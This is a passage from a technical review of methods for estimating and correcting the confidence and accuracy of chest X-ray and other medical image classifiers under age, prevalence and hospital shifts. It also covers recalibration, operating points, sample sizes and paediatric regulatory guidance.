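| 500 at 0.95, 500 at 0.70 | 95%, 70% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 75% |
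| 500 at 0.95, 500 at 0.70 | 75%, 60% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 75% |

All three methods detect none of the accuracy loss in the first row, and neither would any other method that used only the scores. Identical sets of scores produce identical estimates, so a method that correctly estimates 90% accuracy for the adults must also estimate 90% for the children. The second and third rows also have identical scores, although their true accuracy differs by 15 points. In the third row the estimates fall, which might alert a hospital, but none falls as far as the true accuracy.

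### Why no method works for every shift

Using the images as well as the scores does not solve the problem in general. A developer could know everything about the source population, including the diagnoses, and exactly how common each kind of image is in the target population, and still not know how often each kind of image indicates disease there, Pₜ(Y | X). Garg and colleagues prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if the known data and some assumption about the shift leave just one possible Pₜ(Y | X).

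A simple comparison shows why. Suppose that two classifiers agree on every image except one kind, which the first calls diseased and the second healthy. If a share q of the patients with such images have the disease, then

difference in accuracy = (share of such images) × (2q − 1)

A method that could estimate the accuracy of any classifier could therefore be used to find q, and repeating the comparison would give q for every kind of image. These values are enough to build the best possible classifier for the new patients, so estimating accuracy without assumptions is as hard as finding that classifier.

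A developer can estimate accuracy in the target population without labels by assuming either covariate shift or prevalence shift. Under covariate shift, the developer can weight each validation image by Pₜ(X) / Pₛ(X) and calculate the weighted accuracy, as long as the source data contain every kind of image found in the target population. Under prevalence shift, the weights are Pₜ(Y) / Pₛ(Y), and the developer can estimate the target prevalence from the unlabelled images. But the two assumptions give different answers, and the images alone do not show which assumption is correct.

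The earlier classifier with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% can illustrate this. It flagged 650 of 2,000 older patients, and 78% of those reports were right, as were 93% of its negative results. Among 2,000 younger patients it flags only 275. If the only known feature of each image is whether the classifier flags it, both of these explanations fit:

| Assumption | Younger patients with the disease | Positive reports that are right | Accuracy |
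|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 331 (16.5%) | 216 (78%) | 91.3% |
| Prevalence shift | 100 (5%) | 85 (31%) | 89.8% |

The two accuracies are close, but a doctor would treat a positive report very differently if it were right 31% of the time instead of 78%. Garg and colleagues prove a similar result for two overlapping bell curves, where no method is right under both assumptions.

An age shift usually combines both kinds of change, so neither set of weights is quite right. The covariate-shift method can't work for infants if no adult X-ray resembles an infant's, because the adult validation data would then contain no similar images to give more weight to.

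### When average confidence works

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, set out when the simplest method is enough. They prove that average confidence is correct on average, and becomes more precise with more patients, if the scores are calibrated for the new patients. With C = 1 for a right prediction and c for its confidence, averaging the calibration condition P(C = 1 | c) = c over the new patients gives

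accuracy = P(C = 1) = E[c] = mean confidence

The standard deviation of the estimate is at most 1 / (2√n), or about two percentage points for 500 patients.

The same assumption provides a margin of error. Each prediction is like a coin toss with its own probability of success, so the likely range of correct predictions out of n can be calculated. For the 1,000 children in the first row of the table, the 95% interval runs from about 88% to 92%, but true accuracy is 72%. The interval accounts for chance but not for miscalibration, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the estimate is right.

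In their first experiment, Kivimäki's team made the scores calibrated by drawing a confidence score for each prediction and then marking the prediction correct with that probability. As accuracy fell from 89.7% to 83.8%, average confidence stayed close to it, while ATC underestimated it by a growing margin. The second row of the table shows the same error.

Their second experiment used artificial data with two features and seven conventional models, none of them a neural network. The share of hard cases rose from 20% to 60%, but no new kinds of case appeared and the link between features and labels stayed the same, so this was pure covariate shift. The researchers calibrated each model on source data before estimating its accuracy in batches of 500 cases.

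When a curved boundary separated the two classes, the results depended on the model. The accuracy of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell from 92% to 87%, and average confidence stayed within about one point of accuracy throughout. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 1.4 to 26.8 points, so average confidence reflected almost none of the drop.

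Before the shift, logistic regression was the better calibrated of the two models, with a calibration error of 0.1 points compared with 0.4. But it gave easy and hard cases similar scores, and the resulting errors cancelled out only in the original mix of cases. Across all the models and degrees of shift, the error in estimating accuracy from average confidence correlated with calibration error on the shifted data at 0.98 or higher. Kivimäki and colleagues write that average confidence turns the problem of estimating accuracy into one of calibration.

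Difference of confidences (DoC) also depends on calibration, but less strictly. When average confidence is used to estimate accuracy in the target population, the error equals the classifier's overconfidence in that population. With DoC, the error equals the change in overconfidence between the source and target populations.

#### Adjusting calibration to the new mix

If only the mix of images has changed, a developer can try to recalibrate the scores for the new mix without diagnoses. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, describe a method called PAPE. It trains a second classifier to tell source cases from target cases and converts its output h into a weight for each source case:

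w = (nₛ / nₜ) × h / (1 − h)

Here h is the estimated probability that the case comes from the target population, and nₛ and nₜ are the numbers of source and target cases. The method then recalibrates the original classifier on the weighted source cases and averages the new confidence scores.

In the earlier example of clear and obscured X-rays, predictions with a confidence of 0.90 were correct for 95% of clear images and 75% of obscured ones. Three quarters of the adult images were clear, but only a quarter of the children's were. Dividing the children's share of each type by the adults' share gives clear adult images a weight of 1/3 and obscured ones a weight of 3. The weighted accuracy is 0.75 × 1/3 × 95% + 0.25 × 3 × 75% = 80%, which is the children's true accuracy.

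In tests on more than 900 combinations of model and dataset, all using US census data, PAPE gave the best estimates of the methods compared. Medical images are harder because the second classifier has to compare thousands of pixels instead of a short list of facts about each person. Białek and colleagues also give no guarantee under concept shift or for cases outside the range of the source data. The method might therefore help when the patients shift from 70-year-olds to 50-year-olds, but probably not when a classifier validated on adults is first used on infants.

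### Unfamiliar members of a familiar category

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on photographs of familiar and unfamiliar subtypes, including two of the collections that Su and colleagues later used. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for a DenseNet after temperature scaling. The images in both groups also had other changes, such as blur, so the difference between the columns shows how much error the unfamiliar subtypes added.

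| Photographs | Method | Familiar subtypes | Unfamiliar subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | Average confidence | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| | DoC | 10.1 | 25.7 |
| | ATC | 4.0 | 14.5 |
| Nonliving-26 | Average confidence | 16.1 | 29.9 |
| | DoC | 15.6 | 29.3 |
| | ATC | 10.2 | 20.1 |

ATC did best in every comparison, but its accuracy estimates were still off by 14 to 20 points on unfamiliar subtypes. In contrast, ATC was the worse method on Kivimäki's calibrated data. ATC tends to give lower estimates than average confidence does, which helps when a network is overconfident but hurts when it is not.

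Estimating accuracy from the agreement between two networks did little better than using average confidence. This method trains the same network twice from different random starting points and uses the share of images on which the two versions agree as the accuracy estimate. On unfamiliar Living-17 subtypes, the estimate was off by 23.5 points. The two versions presumably made many of the same mistakes, as two classifiers trained on images of the same adults might on images showing a large thymus.

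A developer could also try to use known shifts to learn how confidence relates to accuracy. Garg's team fitted a line relating DoC's estimates to true accuracy on altered photographs of familiar Living-17 subtypes, then used it to correct DoC's estimates on unfamiliar subtypes. This roughly halved DoC's error, to 13 points, but ATC had a smaller error without any such fitting. A line fitted to blurred X-rays of adults could be wrong for sharp X-rays of children.

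### Chest X-rays from three hospitals

Flühmann and colleagues tested these methods on chest X-rays from CheXpert Plus, PadChest and the NIH collection. For each collection, they trained separate classifiers for pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and pneumothorax. They then estimated each classifier's performance on new images from its own collection and from the other two.

They also extended ATC and DoC to measures other than accuracy. The extended versions treat positive and negative predictions separately. For ATC, the steps are:

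1. Among positive predictions in the validation data, find the threshold for which the share of scores above it equals the positive predictive value. Do the same for negative predictions, using the share of them that are right.
2. Among the new patients, take the share of positive predictions above the first threshold as the estimated positive predictive value, and treat negative predictions in the same way.
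3. Multiply each share by the number of predictions of that kind to estimate the true positives and true negatives. The remaining predictions are the false positives and false negatives.

The four counts are enough to calculate sensitivity, specificity or any similar measure. The extended DoC shifts the scores of positive and negative predictions by separate amounts.

The average error in estimated accuracy was 0.7 percentage points on new images from the same collection and about 5 points on images from the other collections. The table gives each method's errors on the other collections, in percentage points.

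| Method | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.4 | 12.4 | 10.3 | 47.6 |
| ATC | 6.4 | 16.0 | 7.3 | 23.6 |
| ATC, extended | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| DoC | 6.8 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.2 |
| DoC, extended | 3.6 | 18.8 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

The extended ATC was the best method overall, but its estimates of positive predictive value were still wrong by 15 points on average. On the original collection, the error was below one point for every method except average confidence, which was already wrong by 47 points. Flühmann's team attribute that 47-point error to poor calibration, but temperature scaling did not consistently help.

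An error of 3 to 7 points in estimated accuracy is hard to judge on its own. Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that, at minimum, the estimation error should be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. Otherwise a hospital would do better to assume that accuracy had not changed. Flühmann's team do not report how much accuracy changed between the collections, so it is unclear whether the methods met this standard. The change may have been small for rare findings, because accuracy on them depends mostly on specificity.

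#### Two controlled shifts

The researchers also created shifts of known size in images from CheXpert Plus. In the first experiment, they added two white bars to some X-rays, mostly those with effusion, so that the presence or absence of the bars matched whether the patient had effusion in 80% of the training images. The classifier learned to use the bars, and the researchers then varied the share of test images in which they were misleading.

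As the share of misleading images rose, accuracy fell, but the estimates of accuracy fell by less. The estimates were too high when misleading images were common and too low when such images were rarer than in training. Apparent age could act like the white bars if a classifier has learned to treat it as evidence of disease. A clinic with many ill young patients would then have more misleading images than the training data, and the estimates would probably be too high.

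In the second experiment, the researchers changed only the prevalence of effusion, from its original 38% to values between 5% and 95%. None of the methods did well on every measure. The original versions of ATC and DoC gave good estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which do not depend on prevalence, but poor estimates of positive predictive value. The extended versions had smaller but still high errors on positive predictive value, and did worse on sensitivity and specificity.

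Such an error can be large, as in the earlier example of 1,000 younger patients, 5% of whom have an enlarged heart. The classifier was calibrated on patients with a prevalence of 25%, where 70% of its positive predictions were right. Among the younger patients, its positive predictions have a mean confidence of 0.66, so average confidence and the extended DoC both give a positive predictive value of 66%. The extended ATC gives 64%, but the true value is 27%. Estimated overall accuracy is 90%, close to the true 88%, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would miss this error.

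### Better calibration and distance checks

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present a more recent tool, MOVAL, in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. A single temperature can make mean confidence match overall accuracy while leaving the classifier overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones. MOVAL instead fits a separate temperature or threshold for each predicted diagnosis, so that estimated and true performance match for each one in the validation data. It then averages the results of several methods calibrated this way.

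For skin lesions, the researchers trained a classifier for seven diagnoses on the HAM10000 collection and tested it on seven collections from other institutions. Unadjusted average confidence was wrong by 20.8 points on average, DoC by 15.3, ATC by 8.3 and MOVAL's combined estimate by 3.9. MOVAL's result is the best among the studies described here for medical images from several unfamiliar institutions, but the researchers combined different methods for different tasks. If they used the test results to choose the methods, the error on new data would be larger.

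Across the skin lesions and two sets of everyday photographs, the combined estimate of accuracy was off by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. The error in estimated positive predictive value was still 24 points. Li and colleagues describe calibration by diagnosis as comparatively robust to prevalence shift, but one of their own tests suggests that this robustness is limited. When the test photographs came only from the two rarest classes in training, calibration by diagnosis reduced the error in estimated accuracy only from 27 points to 22.

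All of these methods rely on the classifier's outputs, but Li's team plan to add a 2023 variant of ATC that also checks how unusual each image is. It measures the average distance between an image's features and those of the most similar training images. If the distance is greater than it is for 99% of validation images, the method counts the prediction as wrong, however high its confidence. This check made ATC more accurate in nearly all of the variant's original tests, none of which concerned age.

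A distance check, which measures how far an image's features are from the training data, could flag a child's image even when its confidence score looks normal. But it may miss an error if the child's features resemble those of an adult with the disease. In Su and colleagues' photographs, unfamiliar subtypes were no further from the training data than familiar ones, and a distance check would have missed most of the errors. It can also count correct predictions as errors. Zamzmi and colleagues' detector flagged 85% of children's X-rays, and counting all of those as errors would put accuracy at 15% or less.

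### Tumour images from two new hospitals

*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) found that confidence fell with performance on microscope images. Guan and Zhou tested PathGen-CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with two short descriptions, one of tumour tissue and one of normal tissue. Three hospitals with the same type of scanner served as the reference. The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two other hospitals, which each used a different scanner.

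Their confidence index measures how far the tumour probability p lies from 0.5:

index = 2 × (average of |p − 0.5|) = 2 × mean confidence − 1

At the first new hospital, the index fell by 0.05 to 0.06 and the AUROC fell by 0.23 to 0.25. At the second, the index rose by 0.09 to 0.12 and the AUROC rose slightly. Tests on the images alone detected a large shift at both hospitals and could not distinguish the harmful change from the harmless one. By one measure, the shift was about twice as large at the hospital where performance did not fall.

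The index therefore fell when performance fell, but gave little idea of how large the loss was. By the formula, a fall of 0.06 in the index is a fall of only 0.03 in mean confidence, so DoC would have estimated a loss of three percentage points in accuracy. Guan and Zhou report AUROC, not accuracy, but a fall of about 0.24 in AUROC would normally go with a loss in accuracy much larger than three points.

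The 40 batches also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each set of 20 came from a single hospital. The study therefore covers only two shifts, and an indicator that rose or fell at random would have a one-in-four chance of getting both directions right. Half the images in every batch showed a tumour, so differences in prevalence could not affect the results.

### What separates the successes from the failures

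The successes and failures differ mainly in how much confidence fell when accuracy fell. In Su and colleagues' ImageNet-25 photographs, unfamiliar subtypes lowered accuracy by 30 points, from 91% to 61%, but lowered mean confidence by only 11 points, so DoC would have estimated an accuracy of 80%. For corrupted images with the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by about 19 points, and the estimate would have been 72%, still 11 points too high.

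Images from a new scanner or clinic probably resemble the corrupted images more than they resemble the unfamiliar subtypes, which may be why confidence scores were useful in the pathology and skin-lesion studies. If so, the scores would give a hospital less warning of a fall in accuracy on sharp X-rays of children, which differ only in anatomy.

Among adults, the images are more likely to fall within the range of the source data, and a change in disease prevalence is the greater concern. If prevalence changes, the estimate of overall accuracy may be close to the true value while the estimated positive predictive value is far too high. Concept shift is worse, because the classifier can remain confident in predictions that are now wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends confidence as a main indicator of reliability only on the assumption that no concept shift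 has occurred.

Choosing the best of several classifiers may be easier than estimating the accuracy of one. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray foundation models, without using diagnoses, on three shifts from one hospital's data to another's. At best, its ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the true one, meaning that only two neighbouring models had swapped places. A similar ranking for children would be useful because the performance of the models that Inácio and colleagues tested varied widely on them. But even a perfect ranking would not show whether the best model was good enough to use.

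Li and colleagues advise MOVAL users to make sure validation and target patients have similar demographics, a condition that an age shift violates. When the relation between confidence and accuracy may have changed, they recommend checking it on a small sample of new patients with known diagnoses.

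## What makes a classifier's confidence usable for a new age group?

Confidence scores become usable for a new age group when someone corrects them with diagnosed cases from that group and checks them on further cases. Some corrections need no diagnoses from the new patients, but they depend on assumptions that an age shift often breaks. Researchers have tested most of the remedies below on changes of hospital or country. Those who tested them on children mostly measured ranking or sensitivity, not confidence.

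### Temperature scaling on the original patients

The cheapest remedy uses only data that the developer already has. With z for the logit and T for the temperature that the developer fits on the source validation set, temperature scaling gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this correction still works at another hospital. They used 202 validation images from Stanford to fit a T for each finding in each of their two networks, then applied these values unchanged to X-rays from Boston. The table shows the Boston results before and after scaling.

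| Network and finding | T | ECE | Mean confidence of wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.833 → 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.746 | 0.181 → 0.181 | 0.721 → 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 0.049 → 0.046 | 0.791 → 0.819 |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.764 | 0.100 → 0.105 | 0.702 → 0.741 |

The ECE hardly changed, but the networks became more confident in their mistakes in all four settings.

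Those four increases are less independent than they look, because the networks were underconfident on the Stanford validation images. Every fitted T was therefore below 1, which raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. At T = 0.746, for example, a score of 0.80 becomes 0.87. If the networks had been overconfident at Stanford, T would have been above 1 and scaling would have lowered the confidence of their mistakes in Boston. That is probably why temperature scaling helped somewhat on Su and colleagues' unfamiliar subtypes, since their networks were already overconfident on familiar ones.

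The experiment shows that the source patients determine the direction of the correction, and that direction may be wrong for the target patients. The fitted values are also uncertain. If pneumothorax was as common in the 202 validation images as in the Stanford collection, where Zhang and colleagues report a rate of 3.5%, only about seven images showed one.

This was a change of hospital rather than age, but the same problem would arise with a classifier that is slightly underconfident in adults and badly overconfident in toddlers. Its ECE for adults would improve while its confidence scores for toddlers got worse.

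### Correcting for how common the disease is

If only the prevalence of the disease has changed, a simple formula can correct the scores. Under pure prevalence shift, only the population odds in Bayes' rule change, so with πₛ and πₜ for the prevalence in the source and target populations,

new odds = old odds × [πₜ / (1 − πₜ)] / [πₛ / (1 − πₛ)]

In the source population of the calibrated classifier for enlarged hearts, 25% of patients had the disease, compared with 5% of the younger patients. The odds of disease fall from 1/3 to 1/19, so the formula multiplies every patient's odds by 3/19, or 0.158. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9, which become 1.42, or a probability of 0.59. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.19. These probabilities exactly match the shares of positive predictions that were correct among the younger patients.

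The correction also changes the results at an operating point of 0.5. The classifier originally flagged 156 of the 1,000 younger patients and found 42 of the 50 enlarged hearts, but after the correction it flags only 31 patients and finds 18. Because the ranking of patients has not changed, a hospital can still find all 42 by lowering the operating point to 0.15. This produces the same 114 false alarms as before, but doctors can now use the scores to judge how likely a false alarm is.

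#### When the images have changed too

The formula fails if healthy or diseased patients look different in the new age group. Suppose a classifier's only evidence is a shadow beside the heart, which appears in 80% of diseased adults and 10% of healthy ones. At a prevalence of 25%, 73% of adults with the shadow have the disease, so the classifier gives them a score of 0.73. The prevalence among children is 5%. The table compares two cases, one in which the shadow is as common in diseased and healthy children as in diseased and healthy adults, and one in which a normal thymus often causes it.

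| | Shadow in 10% of healthy children | Shadow in 40% of healthy children |
|---|---|---|
| Children with the shadow who have the disease | 30% | 10% |
| Original score | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Score corrected with the true prevalence | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Score corrected with a prevalence estimated from the classifier's reports | 0.30 | 0.87 |

In the right-hand column, correcting the score with the true prevalence still leaves it three times too high. Estimating the prevalence from the classifier's own results is worse than making no correction, because it raises a score that was already far too high. The classifier flags 42% of these children, so the usual formula gives a prevalence of (0.42 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 46%. A hospital should therefore take the prevalence from its records of past diagnoses at that age, and check separately whether the images look different.

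A related method changes the operating point and leaves the scores as they are. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026), which uses the children's pneumonia X-rays from Guangzhou, considers an operating point that matches an assumed prevalence in the target population. In the simplest version, a hospital that expects 5% of its patients to have the disease flags the 5% with the highest scores. That would prevent large numbers of alarms about normal thymuses, but in the example above, nine out of ten of the remaining alarms would still be false.

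### Choosing an operating point for each age

A developer who has some diagnosed cases from the new group can choose the operating point directly. This is worth trying when the classifier still ranks the new patients well, as DenseNet-121 did when Chapagai and colleagues moved it from the NIH to Stanford. Its average AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but at the operating points they had chosen at the NIH, its sensitivity fell from 42% to under 1% for edema (fluid in the lungs) and from 41% to 14% for an enlarged heart.

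*Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2024) looked for better operating points for a commercial AI product designed for adults. Using 4,727 X-rays of patients under 19, the team chose the point with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity for each finding and age group. They then applied these points to 2,630 X-rays that the same hospital took over the next three months. The table gives the results for pneumothorax in children aged two or under.

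| X-rays | Operating point | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to choose the point | 15% (adult) | 50% | 99.8% |
| Used to choose the point | 3% (new) | 100% | 94.3% |
| Next three months | 15% (adult) | 40% | 99.7% |
| Next three months | 3% (new) | 60% | 96.9% |

The new point looked perfect on the X-rays that the researchers had used to choose it, but on later ones it still missed two out of five cases. (The rise from 50% to 60% that Laborie and colleagues report takes its starting figure from the earlier X-rays and its final figure from the later ones.)

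These percentages are based on very few cases. Judging by the paper's totals and rates, only eight of the earlier X-rays of young children and five of the later ones showed a pneumothorax. The improvement from 40% to 60% is therefore one extra detection, and it came with roughly 40 more false alarms.

Age may also not be the right variable for choosing an operating point. The best point was also 3% for X-rays taken with portable machines and for those taken from front to back. If staff often X-ray small children in these ways, the technique could explain part of the apparent effect of age. A new operating point can also become less sensitive over time. For consolidation in children over two, the researchers chose 12%, which gave a sensitivity of 93% at first but 68% in the following months.

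The main practical difficulty is finding enough examples of a rare disease. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes a partial solution. The researchers measured sensitivity on 563 X-rays selected to include many abnormal cases. They measured the alarm rate separately on 15,786 routine X-rays, not all of which needed an expert diagnosis. They then lowered the threshold until gaining one more percentage point of sensitivity would have raised the alarm rate by more than one point. Sensitivity for pleural effusion rose from 47% to 87% in outpatients and from 76% to 94% in inpatients. They did not adjust for age, but a children's hospital could use the same approach with an archive of rare cases.

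A new operating point improves the classifier's decisions but leaves its scores unchanged. If a toddler with a score of 4% now gets a positive report, the 4% is still on a scale fitted to adults, so the doctor can't read it as the probability that the toddler has the condition.

### Recalibrating with a few hundred cases

*Platt scaling* corrects the score itself by fitting two numbers, a and b, to diagnosed cases from the new group:

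p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·z + b)))

The number a plays the same role as 1/T in temperature scaling, while b multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, as a prevalence correction does. Because the method fits only two numbers, it can work with few cases. The ranking of patients stays the same as long as a is positive.

In September 2026, Nazim-E-Alam published a test of this method on children's X-rays from three countries. The medical imaging company PYCAD summarizes the main results in *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*. Nazim-E-Alam trained a pneumonia classifier and fitted its temperature and operating point on X-rays from Guangzhou, then tested it on 3,257 X-rays from Bangladesh and 1,077 from Vietnam.

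| | Guangzhou | Bangladesh | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.976 | 0.798 | 0.742 |
| Sensitivity at the original operating point | 95.1% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Sensitivity at a more lenient point, also from Guangzhou data | – | 69.0% | 15.9% |

The classifier still separated children with pneumonia from those without it far better than chance, but at its original threshold it labeled almost no images from outside China as pneumonia. That threshold was extreme, requiring a score above 0.9999. Lowering it recovered much of the lost sensitivity in Bangladesh but little in Vietnam, so the scores themselves must have shifted. The expected calibration error in Bangladesh was 0.258, even though the classifier had been temperature-scaled in Guangzhou.

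Platt scaling with 163 diagnosed X-rays from Bangladesh, 5% of the collection, raised sensitivity on the remaining X-rays to 88.3%. Specificity fell to 47.9%, and the classifier flagged 78.5% of all children. The AUROC was still about 0.80, so high sensitivity was bound to produce many false alarms.

There were only 14.1 of those false alarms per 100 examinations, but the figures imply that about 73% of the Bangladeshi children had pneumonia, which left few healthy children who could trigger one. In an emergency department where 10% of children have pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 47 false alarms per 100 examinations, and only 16% of all alarms would be correct.

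When Nazim-E-Alam repeated the fit 200 times with different sets of 163 X-rays, sensitivity recovered consistently but specificity varied widely, probably because each set contained only about 44 healthy children. Retraining the last block of the network on 326 X-rays did not give a better AUROC than Platt scaling.

In a further test, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.72 for pneumonia in Bangladesh when it received only the background of each image, and 0.67 when it received only the border. Some of its evidence therefore seems to come from outside the lungs, perhaps from how staff took the X-rays. If so, the recalibrated scores could become miscalibrated again after a change of equipment.

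All the patients were children, so the study compares countries rather than age groups. Their ages may have differed between the collections, but the effect of age cannot be separated from the effects of other differences. Moving a classifier from adults to infants could require a larger correction and might preserve the ranking less well.

### How many diagnosed cases are enough?

If a classifier has a true accuracy a in some age band, its accuracy in a random sample of n patients will usually lie within 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n) of a. Setting this margin to five percentage points and solving for n gives

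n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / 0.05²

| True accuracy in the age band | Diagnosed cases needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 385 |
| 72% | 310 |
| 80% | 246 |
| 90% | 139 |

A hospital does not know the true accuracy in advance, so 385 cases is the safe choice. It needs that many for each age band, so five bands would take 1,925. Children under two should have at least one band of their own because they have had the worst results in nearly every study.

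Detecting a large gap between confidence and accuracy takes fewer cases. In the earlier example, the classifier's mean confidence in children was 0.90, but its accuracy was 72%. A radiologist who checked 50 random children would expect 45 correct predictions if the confidence were right, but would find about 36. With 50 cases, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, which is too wide to measure accuracy well but narrow enough to detect the 18-point gap.

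Sensitivity is much harder to measure because only patients with the disease count toward it. If sensitivity is about 85%, estimating it to within five points takes 196 such patients. A random sample would need about 3,900 patients to include that many at a prevalence of 5%, and about 9,800 at 2%. Roughly 2% of the PediCXR training images show an enlarged heart. The three detections out of five in the study of operating points are compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

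Two details can make a sample less informative than its size suggests. If it includes several X-rays of the same child, as in Shin and colleagues' data, their results tend to be alike. With m images per child and a correlation ρ between their errors, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With three images per child and a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same child, a hospital needs twice as many images as it would with one image per child. The sample must also be random, because doctors who check only low-confidence cases will miss the classifier's confident mistakes.

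### Training on children's images

Recalibration cannot help much if the classifier no longer distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones. It then has to learn from images of the new age group, and the gains can be large. Laborie and colleagues describe the effect of such training on several programs that outline organs. Adapting the lung-outlining program to children's lung shapes raised its Dice score from 0.37 to 0.86 in those under two, but only from 0.94 to 0.95 in those aged 11 to 18. A program for CT scans had scored as low as 0.07 on some organs in the youngest children. After training on both adults and children, it scored at least 0.79 on every organ at every age.

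Training on both adults and children usually seems the safer choice. A program that outlines brain regions scored 0.82 in children, which rose to 0.90 after further training on children alone and to 0.89 after further training on both groups. In adults, its score fell slightly, from 0.715 to 0.698 with children alone and to 0.704 with both groups.

Images of children from one hospital may not be enough, however. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Building Robust Pediatric Chest X-ray Classification Models*, Cheng, Starosolski and Subramanian (2024) took a network trained on 731,075 adult X-rays and fine-tuned it for pneumonia detection on 5,641 X-rays of children aged up to 16. The fine-tuned network's AUROC was 0.81 on the Guangzhou collection but 0.52 on PediCXR, barely better than guessing. Most of the children in PediCXR were under two, while ages in the training set were more evenly spread.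 By the researchers' measure, the training images differed more from PediCXR than from a collection of adult X-rays.

Adding two steps before the usual fine-tuning improved the results. First, a small network increased the contrast in the lungs and removed printed text from the images. The classifier then trained on X-rays without diagnoses, learning to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. The AUROC rose to 0.92 on the Guangzhou images and 0.70 on PediCXR, without any training on either. Further training on less than a tenth of the diagnosed images from each collection matched the best result of ordinary fine-tuning.

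A similar strategy worked for tuberculosis, whose signs are less distinct in children than in adults. *Multi-view deep learning framework for the detection of chest X-rays* describes a classifier that was first trained on 114,173 adult X-rays and takes a front and a side view of each child as input. After further training, it had an AUROC of 0.903 on X-rays from children.

These results concern outlines and ranking, and do not show that confidence is right after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the logits, so any earlier temperature or operating point no longer applies. A developer needs separate sets of children's images for training, recalibration and the final check. The perfect sensitivity in Shin and colleagues' earlier X-rays illustrates what can happen without a separate check. Inácio and colleagues compared deeper fine-tuning on adults alone, but this cannot replace children's images.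 Kurian and colleagues' decorrelation method evens out error rates across ages but does not establish that the scores are calibrated.

### Correcting each age group

A developer with diagnosed cases from several age groups can fit a separate correction for each. This becomes unreliable when the groups are small, and more so when age is combined with sex or other characteristics. *Multiaccuracy* is a less demanding alternative. For every group g in a chosen list, it requires the average predicted risk to be close to the actual share of patients with the disease:

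| average p in g − share of g with the disease | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The groups can overlap, for example "over 70", "women" and "women over 70". A typical procedure looks for a group that breaks the condition, shifts the scores of its members, and repeats this until no group does.

Errors in a classifier's confidence that cancel between age groups in the original mix of patients may not cancel in a different mix. If the developer removes the error within each group, the average stays correct for any mix of ages, as long as nothing changes within the groups.

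In *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) corrected models on one population and tested them on others that differed in place and time or through migration. On average, the gap between predicted and actual risk in the new populations fell by 72%, and its variation between groups defined by combinations of age, gender and socioeconomic status fell by 71%.

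These were clinical prediction models, not image classifiers, but the method doesn't depend on the kind of data, so it could be applied to an image classifier's scores too. It cannot correct for an age group that is missing from the data, such as infants in a collection of adults. It also controls only averages. If half of a group has a score of 0.8, the other half has 0.2, and half of each has the disease, the scores pass the test but are useless for any single patient.

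### What radiologists and regulators require

*AI implementation in pediatric radiology for patient safety* (Shelmerdine, Naidoo and Kelly, 2025) presents the joint position of six radiology societies, including the American College of Radiology. The societies call for child-specific safety ratings, data from diverse groups of children and measurable transparency standards. They advise hospitals to start with a pilot, monitor performance continuously against defined benchmarks, and have clear procedures for handling disagreements with the software and reporting harm. A hospital could use the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each age band as one of these benchmarks.

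According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging*, an August 2026 review by Gupta and colleagues calls for developers to evaluate their products separately by age and to keep monitoring them in use. Until there is stronger evidence, the reviewers want radiologists to check every result in children. Under that rule, no hospital would accept a child's result based on the classifier's confidence alone, although a misleading score could still influence the radiologist.

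United States law requires less. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) explain in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* that the labelling rules for medical devices, unlike those for drugs, give no instructions about age. Children's devices also have no separate legal standard of evidence, so reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decide case by case. The FDA's device centre counts patients under 22 as paediatric, while its drug centre stops at 16.

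Researchers read the official statements of intended use for 948 AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024, and 565 (60%) did not mention age. Another 102 referred to patients of all ages or to adults and children in general, but none of these had a registered clinical trial that would show whether children took part. Only 42 devices, including 18 of the 723 in radiology, specified an age range that included patients under 18. Five separate products were exclusively for children.

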